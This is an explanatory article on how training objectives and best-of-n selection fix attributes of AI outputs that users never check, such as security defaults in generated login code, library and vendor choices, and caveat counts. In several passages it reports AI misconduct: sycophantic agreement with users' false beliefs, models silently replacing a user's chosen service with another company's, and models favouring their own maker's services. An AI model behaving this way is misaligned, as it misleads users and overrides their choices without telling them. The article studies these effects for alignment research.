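# How a Generator's Training Objective Shapes the Attributes of Its Proposals That No One Examines

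## What a person settles by choosing among AI proposals, and what stays open

Generative AI systems can produce different text, code, images or plans each time they are given the same request, so people often ask for several versions and keep the one they like best. The AI system is the *generator*, each version is a *proposal*, and the person who picks is the *selector*. An *attribute* is any property in which proposals can differ, such as length, tone, security or the supplier that a plan relies on.

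A selector looks at only a few attributes of a proposal, but the proposal has a value for all of them. A draft contract names a court for disputes whether or not the client reads that clause. An *unseen attribute* is one that the selector does not perceive or check when choosing, so something other than the selector has fixed its value. The generator's training, which increases a particular quantity called the *training objective*, helps determine that value. The objective might be the approval of human raters or the number of tests a program passes. How far it influences unseen attributes is a question for machine learning, software security and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

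### Eight versions of a login function

A developer building a small web shop might ask a coding assistant for a login function and get eight versions. The developer runs each one, sees that the right password opens the account and a wrong one does not, and keeps the version with the tidiest code. This settles whether the function runs and how its code looks, but leaves open how it stores passwords, whether it locks an account after many wrong guesses, and how long a visitor stays logged in, among other things.

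In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave nearly this request to five current coding assistant set-ups: Google Antigravity, Cursor, OpenAI Codex, and GitHub Copilot with two different Claude models. Their basic prompt asked for a "production-ready" web application with registration and login pages, and did not mention security. The applications usually worked. All five passed user input to the database as parameters, which stops attackers from running database commands through the login box. None locked an account after repeated failures, a standard defence against someone trying thousands of passwords. Four scrambled the stored passwords with a deliberately slow function, which makes a stolen password list slower to crack, while the fifth used SHA, which is much faster. Three of the five kept browser scripts from reading the session cookie.

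Someone choosing among these five applications would unknowingly choose the scrambling method, and could not get a lockout from any of them. The researchers recorded one verdict per tool and prompt, so their results show how tools differ, but not how much eight drafts from one tool would differ. Tools can differ sharply, and *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) shows that, for the same simple login page, Perplexity's code stored passwords in plain text while CodeWhisperer's hashed them.

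In the 14 coding sessions behind *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. The other twelve did not review for security, or said they were satisfied with code that still had holes in it. Running the code does little to reveal such problems, because code can work and still be insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly. It also cites a user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) draws on the same study for its premise that the generator's default ships if the person does not supply the security requirement. A *default* is the value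 an attribute takes when neither the request nor the selector settles it.

### How much one pick can carry

Choosing one of n proposals conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Choosing among eight proposals conveys at most three bits, and the developer would have to compare 1,024 versions to convey ten. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses the same logarithm to rate a result by the probability that a random draw would do at least as well, so a one-in-eight result counts as three bits.

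Three bits run out quickly. Suppose the developer wants several yes-or-no attributes at once, and each draft has each of them with probability one half, independently. The chance that at least one of eight drafts has the full set falls like this:

| Attributes wanted together | Chance that one of eight drafts has them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.8% |

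Even that assumes the developer inspects every attribute on the list. If the developer chooses by tidiness alone, the choice affects password storage only where the two are correlated.

The three-bit ceiling is generous. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied *best-of-n*, which means producing n proposals and keeping the one that scores highest. The developer's taste can stand in for the score. They measured how far this moves the output from what the generator produces unaided, using KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. Their upper bound is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms.

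To derive the formula, let u be the share of all possible outputs, from 0 to 1, that a given output outscores. For a single draft, u is uniform. For the best of n drafts, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by that factor. Under the new density, the average of ln(u) is −1/n, so the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8, this is 1.2 nats, or about 1.7 bits. Only an output at the very top of the ranking becomes eight times as probable.

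The shift is even smaller when there are few distinct outcomes. In Beirami and colleagues' coin example, the generator gives a good or a bad output with equal probability, so the shift never exceeds one bit, however many drafts the selector sees.

A person can also add information through the prompt. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay about making illustrations with an image generator, the writer Gwern estimates that the choices behind one finished picture add up to less than 65 bits. Each pick from four images contributes less than two bits, and a prompt of about forty characters contributes less than twenty. Gwern treats these figures as upper limits because a person's choices are partly predictable. By this accounting, a sentence in the prompt can add as much information as several rounds of picking.

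Asking for an attribute does not always produce it. When Singh and colleagues added the word "secure" to their prompt, one of the five set-ups added an account lockout. When they pasted in a long list of official password guidelines, four did. All five had it only after the researchers made the assistants audit their own code against the list and revise it. Nor can a developer simply specify every requirement. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models' performance could drop by 19% as prompts specified more requirements, because the models lost track of long instructions and because requirements can conflict.

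### The odds of a hidden flaw

Suppose each draft has, with probability p, a flaw that the developer does not see. If nothing the developer looks at is connected with the flaw, the chosen draft also has the flaw with probability p. This is because the total probability is the chance of picking draft 1 times p, plus the chance of picking draft 2 times p, and so on, and the chances of picking add up to one. With p = 1%, the developer ends up with the flaw one time in a hundred, the same as if they had taken the first draft unread.

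The bad case is a flaw that makes a draft look better. This could easily happen with the login function, because a version with no code for counting failed attempts is shorter and tidier. In the extreme, a flawed draft is always chosen if there is one. The chosen draft then has the flaw if any of the eight has it, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the eight separate probabilities, n × p, or 8%. If the drafts are independent, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 7.7%. In a milder case, where a flawed draft is three times as likely to be chosen as any one clean draft, the probability is about 2.4%.

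Someone who chooses among eight drafts without seeing the flaw has a 1% to 8% chance of picking a draft that has it. The chance is lower if the flaw makes drafts look worse, because choosing by looks then screens out some of the flawed drafts. Someone who checks for the flaw ends up with it only when all eight drafts have it.

AI safety theory has a bound similar to the n-times-p bound. It concerns the quantilizer, a hypothetical agent that picks at random from the top few per cent of a reference distribution, such as the things a person might ordinarily do, instead of taking the best action it can find. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Jessica Taylor's proof that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the whole reference distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. *Quantilizers and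 Generative Models* connects this to AI drafts by describing sampling a generative model several times and returning the top output as a simple quantilizer.

Two weaknesses that Taylor identified also apply here. The guarantee is only as good as the reference distribution, and it weakens over repeated choices. If a program contains a hundred functions, each chosen blind with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is 63%.

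The dependence on the reference distribution matters more here. Choosing among eight drafts can multiply the generator's rate of a flaw by at most eight. If that rate is one in a million, even the worst selector picks a flawed draft at most eight times in a million. If the rate is close to 100%, as it seems to have been for the missing lockout, the bound rules nothing out and choosing changes almost nothing. The generator's training determines this rate, p.

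### What each stage of training scores

A generator of this kind goes through several rounds of training, and AI companies vary the order and the mix.

Engineers first train a *base model* to predict text, using an enormous body of writing that includes public program code. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The score is the logarithm of that probability. It doesn't measure the quality of the text, so training rewards the model for predicting a login function that stores passwords in plain text just as it does for predicting one that hashes them.

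*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with example conversations, where the score is again how probable the model makes the example answer. The next stage uses human preferences. A person sees two answers to the same request and says which is better, and engineers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a number. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes the standard method, which assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the number. This probability is 50% when the two numbers are equal, 73% when A's is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher.

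The generator then writes answers, the reward model gives each one a score, called its *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually add a *KL penalty* for moving the outputs away from those of the starting model, so training increases the average reward minus some multiple of the KL divergence.

Raters work under the same limits as the developer with eight drafts. Xing notes that they attend to what is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence. When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to see. The reward model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases.

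Reinforcement learning on checkable results replaces the rater with a program. The generator writes a function, tests run it, and the reward might be 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. Training makes successful attempts more probable. Tests for a login function would try a right password and a wrong one. Unless someone also writes a test that sends fifty wrong passwords in a row, the function earns the same reward with or without a lockout.

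### Where an unseen value can come from

The request alone does not determine a model's defaults. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that a version only a few months newer was 48% less likely to "produce skimmable outputs" when the prompt did not ask for them. In 41.1% of cases across their tests, a model met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, which they think is probably due to post-training, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather.

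The value of an unseen attribute can come from three sources, and any of them could explain why a single draft has no lockout. One is chance. The generator samples each fragment according to its probabilities, so when several values are about equally probable, the draft has whichever one was drawn. Another is the training data. The generator's probabilities initially reflected its training text, and Singh and colleagues warn that models trained on public code may reproduce its old vulnerabilities and insecure defaults.

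The remaining source is pressure from the training objective. Post-training may have made one value more common because the reward favoured it, or because it tends to accompany something else that the reward favoured. The second kind of change is a *by-product shift*, and its size depends on how strongly the attribute correlates with the reward. Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is one suspected effect of this pressure.

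## Attributes the objective does not touch: chance and inherited habit

If the tests for a login function never check how long a visitor stays logged in, training does not directly favour thirty minutes over thirty days. It could still favour one of them through a by-product shift. If it does not, the session length comes from chance or from the training data, and chance can act at two different points.

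The value may be a *fresh draw*, which the generator samples anew for each draft, so that one developer gets thirty minutes and another gets thirty days. It may instead be a *frozen draw*, settled by chance during training. A second training run with different random numbers might have produced a model that writes thirty days, but the company released the first model, which writes thirty minutes for everybody. Or the value may be an *inherited habit*. If most login code in the training text uses thirty minutes, any model trained on that text will probably use it too.

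A developer who reads one draft cannot tell whether chance or inherited habit produced the value in it. The difference shows up across many drafts and many users.

### Why a frozen draw does not average out

Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of occurring, and a million people each ask for one draft. With fresh draws, about 10,000 of them get the flaw, give or take a hundred. With a frozen draw, the expected number is also 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the flaw and a 1% chance that all million do.

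In general, let P be the rate at which a model produces the flaw, which varies from one training run to the next. If N people use the same model, the variance of the share who get the flaw is

Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/N.

The second term comes from fresh draws and disappears as N grows. The first does not contain N, so adding users does not reduce it, but dividing them evenly among K independently trained models reduces it to Var(P)/K.

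Freezing the draw also limits what a selector can achieve. A developer who checks eight drafts for the flaw will almost certainly find a clean one if each draft is a fresh draw. If the draw is frozen, either all eight have the flaw or none does, so the developer can detect the flaw but has no clean draft to choose instead. For the program with a hundred functions, freezing the draw lowers the chance of at least one flaw from 63% to 1%, but in that 1% of cases all hundred functions have it.

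Real models lie between these extremes, because training sets a probability for each value and seldom pushes it all the way to 0 or 1.

### Equal scores, different models

Engineers usually check a new model on *held-out data*, examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

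One of their experiments trained the same image classifier fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the *random seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator and so determines, among other things, the model's initial settings. On held-out photographs, the fifty models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores on the pixelated copies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the fifty models would be about eleven points apart.

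Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict a model's score on the pixelated images, so an engineer who used it to pick one of the fifty models would be in the same position as the developer who picks a login function by tidiness.

A larger classifier trained on much more data was more accurate, but its accuracy still depended on the random seed. Over thirty repeats of its final training stage, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

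The researchers ran a similar experiment on language. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, five times from scratch with different seeds, then made twenty versions of each copy by training it further to rate how similar two sentences are. All hundred versions did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. For a range of professions, the researchers then measured how much more similar each version rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". They compared these results with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was 0.3 for some versions and 0.7 for others, and it had little to do with how well a version did on the original task.

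A bias that came only from the data should have been about equally strong in every copy, so this spread is evidence of a frozen draw. But even the weakest correlation was positive, so the seed seems to have determined only how strongly each copy associated professions with gender, while the direction came from their shared training text.

These models are small by current standards, and retraining a frontier model fifty times to measure the effect would be very expensive. But the results from the larger image classifier are a reason to doubt that scale alone removes the problem.

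### How optimisation enlarges an accident

Chance can also enter during post-training, because the reward model is itself a trained network with its own seed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained the same language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, with the seed determining the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then used human comparisons to train five reward models from each copy, giving 25 of each size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest reward models predicted the human choice 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

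By the usual check, then, the 25 were interchangeable. To see whether they would make the same choices, the researchers had them pick the best of several summaries by the same generator. For the largest size, pairs of reward models agreed on the winner this often:

| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Agreement by pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
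| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

The reward models always agreed far more often than chance would predict, so they did learn something in common. But the more summaries they chose from, the more often two of them picked different winners. Each model also overrated its own winners. It scored them 0.15 higher than models with other pretraining seeds did when choosing between two summaries, and 0.53 higher when choosing among 64.

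Reinforcement learning applies much stronger selection than this. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a generator against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its outputs agreed less and less as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty. They argue that this happens because human comparisons determine the scores only for outputs like those the raters saw, and training moves the generator away from those outputs.

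A small difference in reward can matter a lot when the KL penalty is weak. For a fixed reward model, the ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start out equally probable, and one scores 0.1 higher purely because of the reward model's seed. That answer ends up with 58% of their combined probability at λ = 0.3, 88% at λ = 0.05, and more than 99.99% at λ = 0.01. Eisenstein and colleagues used all three values when they trained an assistant. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so these figures show the direction and rough scale of the effect.

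The same formula explains one way post-training can reduce a generator's variety. The reward term gives no credit for variety, so if one answer scores highest, the average reward is greatest when the generator gives that answer every time. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and it preserves the starting model's mixture only where the differences in reward are small compared with λ. Post-training can therefore give an attribute nearly the same value in every draft, even if the base model was evenly split on it and no rater had an opinion about it.

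Averaging several reward models removes some of the effect of chance. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to judge the chosen summaries against ordinary drafts. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Those chosen by an average of five models won 90% of the time when the models had different pretraining seeds and 87.3% when they had the same one, presumably because models with the same pretraining seed shared more of their errors.

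Averaging reward models cannot remove an error that they all share. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against three of the five reward models, or against their average, about half of the generator's answers were lists. When an attribute shifts in the same direction under several seeds, the change looks more like a by-product shift than an accident.

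### What a model does when the prompt is silent

Researchers can seldom rerun the training of current assistants, but they can leave something out of a prompt and count how often the model supplies it anyway. Yang and colleagues carefully chose which requirements to test and found that models almost always met 41.1% of them when they were unstated.

They worked with three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each, they extracted candidate requirements from published prompts and had GPT-4o suggest more by brainstorming ways a response could fail and looking for faults in the outputs of smaller models. They removed near-duplicates and overly specific items, then asked three people to mark the requirements they thought important. They kept every requirement that at least one person marked, which left twenty per task. One requirement was that travel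 advice mention visa rules, and another was that a code explanation begin with a summary.

Each test prompt stated only ten of the twenty requirements, and the researchers rotated them so that every requirement appeared equally often. Short programs or a language model checked each output, and on a sample the language model's verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time. The researchers tested Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and counted a requirement as met by default if outputs satisfied it at least 98% of the time when the prompt omitted it.

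This is a strict standard, so the 41.1% consists of stable defaults that a user would see in nearly every draft. The models may still have met some of the other 58.9% part of the time. If outputs satisfied a requirement half the time, for example, whether a user got it would be a matter of luck. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs satisfied it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

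The 70.7% figure for format requirements needs some caution, because only five of the sixty requirements (8.3%) concerned format. The 22.9% figure for conditional requirements is based on a larger share of the list, 40%. Models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts without being told to, so developers had often asked for what they would have got anyway.

Model updates changed these defaults. The researchers compared versions within each model family, three of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, a requirement's success rate usually held steady or improved, but it fell in 22.9% of cases. When a prompt did not state a requirement, success fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt did state it. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 14% less likely than the May version to mention customer support information.

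A user who relied on such a default would have lost it without changing the prompt. The change affected everyone who moved to the new version, as it would if a random draw had been frozen into that version. But it may not have been due to chance, since a new version can also differ in its data and training objective.

### Libraries and vendors that nobody asked for

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the usual tests of coding agents treat the choice of library, a package of ready-made code, as incidental. A program can pass every test even if it uses a library that duplicates something the project already has. To the extent that training rewards resemble these tests, they do not favor one library over another when the program passes with either.

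*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from six developers on the same programming tasks without naming a library. NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were by far the three most common libraries in all eight. If chance had filled the gap, the models should have differed in their choices. For 305 tasks the reference solution did not use NumPy, but at least some of the models' answers did for 192 of them. The prompt's instruction to use an external library could have inflated this number, although the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt.

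The agreement was stronger still when the researchers asked each model a hundred times for the first code of a new database project. Seven of the eight models used the SQLAlchemy library every time, and the eighth used it 99% of the time. Random choices made anew each time would not be this consistent, and eight models would be unlikely to settle on the same library by separate accidents. An inherited habit is the natural explanation. Twist and colleagues suggest that one likely cause is the prevalence of certain libraries in public code, along with post-training.

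*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found similar evidence in real software projects. The libraries in changes submitted by coding agents followed the norms of each language, with React used for TypeScript, and NumPy and pandas for Python.

Using the popular library is often sensible because it is well documented and other programmers know it, but the habit is less helpful when the usual choice suits the task badly. Twist and colleagues asked models to write the initial code for projects in which speed matters, such as a trading platform, without naming a programming language. The models used Python in 58% of cases, although a compiled language would usually be faster, and never used Rust. When asked for advice, the models recommended languages and libraries that corresponded only weakly to those in their code.

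The choice of a vendor matters more, because it commits the user to paying a company. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on thirty kinds of coding task that need an outside service, running each request twenty times. It measured concentration among vendors with the Gini index. With five vendors, the index is 0 if each gets a fifth of the code and 0.8 if one gets everything; with more vendors it can come closer to 1. The median was 0.80. One model, DeepSeek-V2.5, used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs.

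Market share does not fully explain this. More than 30% of the programs used Amazon's cloud services, close to Amazon's 32% market share, but only 2% used Microsoft Azure, which had 23% of the market. Without access to the training data, the researchers could not tell whether Azure is scarce in public code or a later stage of training reduced its share. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for "open-source services", an unusual way to request commercial cloud hosting.

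Telling the models to be fair and objective did not lower the concentration. Asking for several programs that each used a different service lowered the Gini index by 0.10 on average. A developer who wants a choice of vendors has to ask for different ones, because eight drafts from an ordinary prompt may all use the same vendor.

Zhang and colleagues gave models working or faulty code and asked them to repair, translate or otherwise change it. Some models replaced the service the user had already chosen with another company's, which happened in 2% of responses. In their user study, 87% of participants did not notice the replacement.

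An inherited habit that all models share is hard to separate from a model's preference for its own company's products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared ten models whose makers sell cloud or AI services, or have a close partner that does, with three whose makers have no such tie to the vendors in the test. For twenty tasks that several vendors could serve, they measured how often each of the ten models used services from its maker or its maker's partner, and subtracted how often the three unaffiliated models used the same services. This removes whatever popularity the vendor has with all models.

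For six of the ten, a statistically significant excess of up to 18.8 percentage points remained. The excess reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents and built ten-file projects. In one task, Amazon's models wrote code for Amazon's messaging service, while all the other models wrote code for Google's.

Random seeds would have scattered these models in all directions, so something about the companies' training pushed each model towards favoring its own company. A company's data may contain more of its own documentation, or its post-training examples may use its own products. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither requires that anyone intended the result.

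The agents also repeated early choices. Catal and colleagues looked at projects in which the first file used the model's own vendor, then at later files whose tasks did not depend on it, such as translation or document storage. In the strongest case, 90.3% of those later files used the same vendor. One unexamined choice in the first file can thus decide many others, though a developer might well prefer to deal with a single vendor.

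### Little variety within a model, and little between models

Part of the sameness within one model comes from its sampling *temperature*, T, a setting that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.7, a library that the model would otherwise choose 80% of the time over a single rival is chosen 88% of the time. Twist and colleagues found that models with default temperatures between 0.6 and 0.7 used fewer distinct libraries in new projects than those with a default of 1.0. Across the study's hundreds of smaller tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 libraries, though Python programmers regularly download thousands.

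Using several companies' models would restore variety only if their habits differed. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent coding agents, two running Anthropic's Claude models and two running OpenAI's, on six choices where both options pass the same tests. One was whether a web service should send an ID as a number or as text. With no earlier code to imitate, all four agents favoured the same option in each case.

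If each default were an independent coin toss, four agents would agree on all six about once in 262,000 tries. Two models from the same company are hardly independent, but two independent companies would still agree on all six only once in 64 tries. Some of the agreement may come from the project's data model, which already stored identification numbers as integers, so sending a number was also the simplest thing to write.

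Such agreement weakens the protection that using several models should give. If the rates at which K models produce a flaw have a correlation of ρ, spreading users among them reduces the first term of the variance to Var(P) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). With four models, that term falls by 75% if the models are independent, but by only 7.5% if the correlation is 0.9.

The agreement may not last, either. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites work showing that library choices shift between successive model versions in the same tool.

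The defaults in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were shared and stable, but they were easy to override. When all the existing code in a project used the opposite option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 trials. They chose the non-default option 96% of the time when three files dealing with the same kind of data used it, and 4% of the time when the three files dealt with a different kind. When the existing code conflicted with what the user wanted, a written rule with explicit priority led to working code of the desired kind in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 for an example without the rule. But a developer can write such a rule only for an attribute they have thought of.

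## How an attribute moves when it is only correlated with the reward

Raters who compare two answers to a medical question may never think about caveats, the sentences that warn of exceptions and doubts. But if raters favour confident answers, and confident answers tend to have fewer caveats, training makes caveats rarer even though nobody scored them. The size of this shift follows from the e^(r/λ) formula, which gives the ideal solution for a reward r and a KL penalty of strength λ.

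### Where the formula comes from

For one fixed request, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to output y, and let r(y) be that output's reward. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximise

(average of r under π) − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL(π‖π₀) is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) under π. Papers differ in notation: some write β for λ, and others write β for 1/λ.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, solves this without calculus. The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The candidate solution is

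π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/λ) under π₀, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = λ ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ ln Z. Substituting this for r in the objective shows that, for any π whatsoever, the objective equals

λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its best value, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique solution. Any other π falls short by exactly λ · KL(π‖π*), which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls the regret. The proof requires Z to be finite, which is true whenever rewards have an upper limit.

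For any two outputs a and b, the formula gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) · e^((r(a) − r(b))/λ).

If proposals a and b have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the starting model, however weak the penalty. Login functions that pass the tests become more common and those that fail become less common, but the split between thirty-minute and thirty-day sessions among the passing ones does not change.

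With a pass-or-fail reward, an attribute's average can only move from its value over all drafts towards its value over the drafts that pass. If 80% of all drafts lack an account lockout, and 90% of the passing drafts do, this training can raise the rate to 90% at most. If the starting model never produces a particular value of an attribute, that value's probability stays at zero, even if the reward would have favoured it.

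### The covariance rule

We call 1/λ the *pressure*. At zero pressure, the generator is the starting model. Differentiating the formula with respect to the pressure shows that the log of each output's probability changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the generator's current average reward. An output therefore becomes more probable as the pressure rises only while its reward is above that average.

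Let g(y) be the amount of some attribute in output y, such as the number of caveats. The average of g changes at the rate

sum over y of π(y) · g(y) · (r(y) − r̄) = Cov(g, r).

This is the covariance of the attribute and the reward under the current generator. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove it as part of an explanation of why training on human preferences can make models agree with users' false beliefs. A covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, σ_g for the attribute and σ_r for the reward. While the pressure is mild, the covariance has not had time to change much, so the total shift is approximately

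ρ · σ_g · σ_r/λ.

For an attribute that an output either has or lacks, the covariance with reward is p(1 − p) times the gap in average reward between outputs with and without it, where p is the share that have it. For the same gap, an attribute that half of the outputs have moves about 25 times as fast at first as one that 1% have. Training is therefore slow to change a default that nearly all outputs share, whatever raters think of it.

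The relevant covariance is computed across answers to the same request, then averaged over requests. Answers to medical questions may contain more caveats than answers to cooking questions, and may also earn lower rewards. But the generator does not choose the question, so in the ideal solution that correlation does not change how many caveats it writes.

Shapira and colleagues also checked the rule on language models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a reward model pick the best of n responses from an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less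 common on the others. They had measured the score gap on a different model's responses, so this is fair evidence that the sign of the covariance predicts the direction of the shift, but it does not test whether the covariance predicts the size.

### Bell curves, and an example with caveats

The shift in the attribute's average is easiest to calculate when the reward and the attribute jointly follow a bell curve under the starting model. Multiplying a bell curve in r by e^(r/λ) gives another bell curve with the same spread and a centre that is higher by σ_r²/λ. The multiplier depends only on the reward, so among answers with any given reward the attribute keeps its old distribution. Its average therefore still changes by ρ · σ_g/σ_r for each extra unit of reward. The total shift is the product of the two, ρ · σ_g · σ_r/λ, which is the same expression as before but is now exact at any pressure.

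Choosing the best of n drafts works in nearly the same way. If m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the chosen draft's approval is on average m standard deviations above the mean, and the attribute shifts by ρ · σ_g · m. For other distributions, Shapira and colleagues give the exact shift as n · Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹), where u is the share of possible outputs that a draft outscores.

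| Drafts to choose from | Expected maximum | Shift for a correlation of −0.2, in standard deviations of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | −0.21 |
| 8 | 1.42 | −0.28 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −0.47 |
| 450 | 3.00 | −0.60 |

Suppose the number of caveats in an answer has a correlation of −0.2 with approval and σ_r/λ is 3, for example because rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 and λ is 0.1. Training then lowers the average number of caveats by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations. If a user with the same tastes picks the best of four drafts from the trained generator, the average falls by about another 0.2 standard deviations. If the starting model averages five caveats per answer with a standard deviation of two, training lowers the average to 3.8, and the user's choice lowers it to about 3.4. The typical chosen answer has fewer caveats than 79% of the starting model's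 answers.

Most of this change happened before the user saw any drafts. To match the effect of training, a user would have to pick the best of roughly 450 drafts from the starting model (last row of the table).

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. It explains only 4% of the variation in approval, and a reader comparing a handful of answers would probably not notice it. Approval could correlate this strongly with as many as 25 mutually uncorrelated attributes, because the squares of such correlations add up to at most one. Training at this pressure could move each of the 25 by 0.6 standard deviations.

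*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that engineers often adjust λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. For bell curves, the divergence D equals (σ_r/λ)²/2, so the shift is ρ · σ_g · √(2D). In the caveat example, D is 4.5 nats, and doubling it would increase the shift in caveats by about 41%.

Training and best-of-n selection also behave alike even if we don't assume a bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-n with an idealised version of training that reweights 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by e^(r/λ). Under both methods, the gain in true quality, measured by a separate "gold" reward, grew with the square root of the logarithm of the comparison budget.

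### Selection on correlated traits in biology

Breeders meet the same effect in animals. In an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959, breeders selected silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares this to what reinforcement learning does to language models.

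A trait can change because it affects reproduction itself, or because it is correlated with another trait that does. The standard way to analyse such cases goes back to *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983). Biologists write the change in a set of traits as a matrix of genetic covariances multiplied by a list of *selection gradients*, each of which is the effect of one trait on reproductive success with the other traits held fixed. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*, separates a trait's change into a direct part, from its own gradient, and an indirect part, from the gradients of the traits that vary with it.

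The caveat example can be split this way. Suppose confidence has a correlation of 0.4 with approval and −0.5 with caveats. If raters respond only to confidence, caveats have a correlation of 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 with approval, the figure assumed above. The gradient for caveats themselves is zero, so two equally confident answers would earn the same approval on average, however many caveats they contained. Training still lowers caveats by 0.6 standard deviations.

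A correlation of −0.2 between caveats and reward could arise because raters reward confidence and confident answers contain fewer caveats, or because raters dislike caveats and have no opinion about confidence. Engineers could stop the drift in the first case by taking confidence out of the reward, but that would not help in the second.

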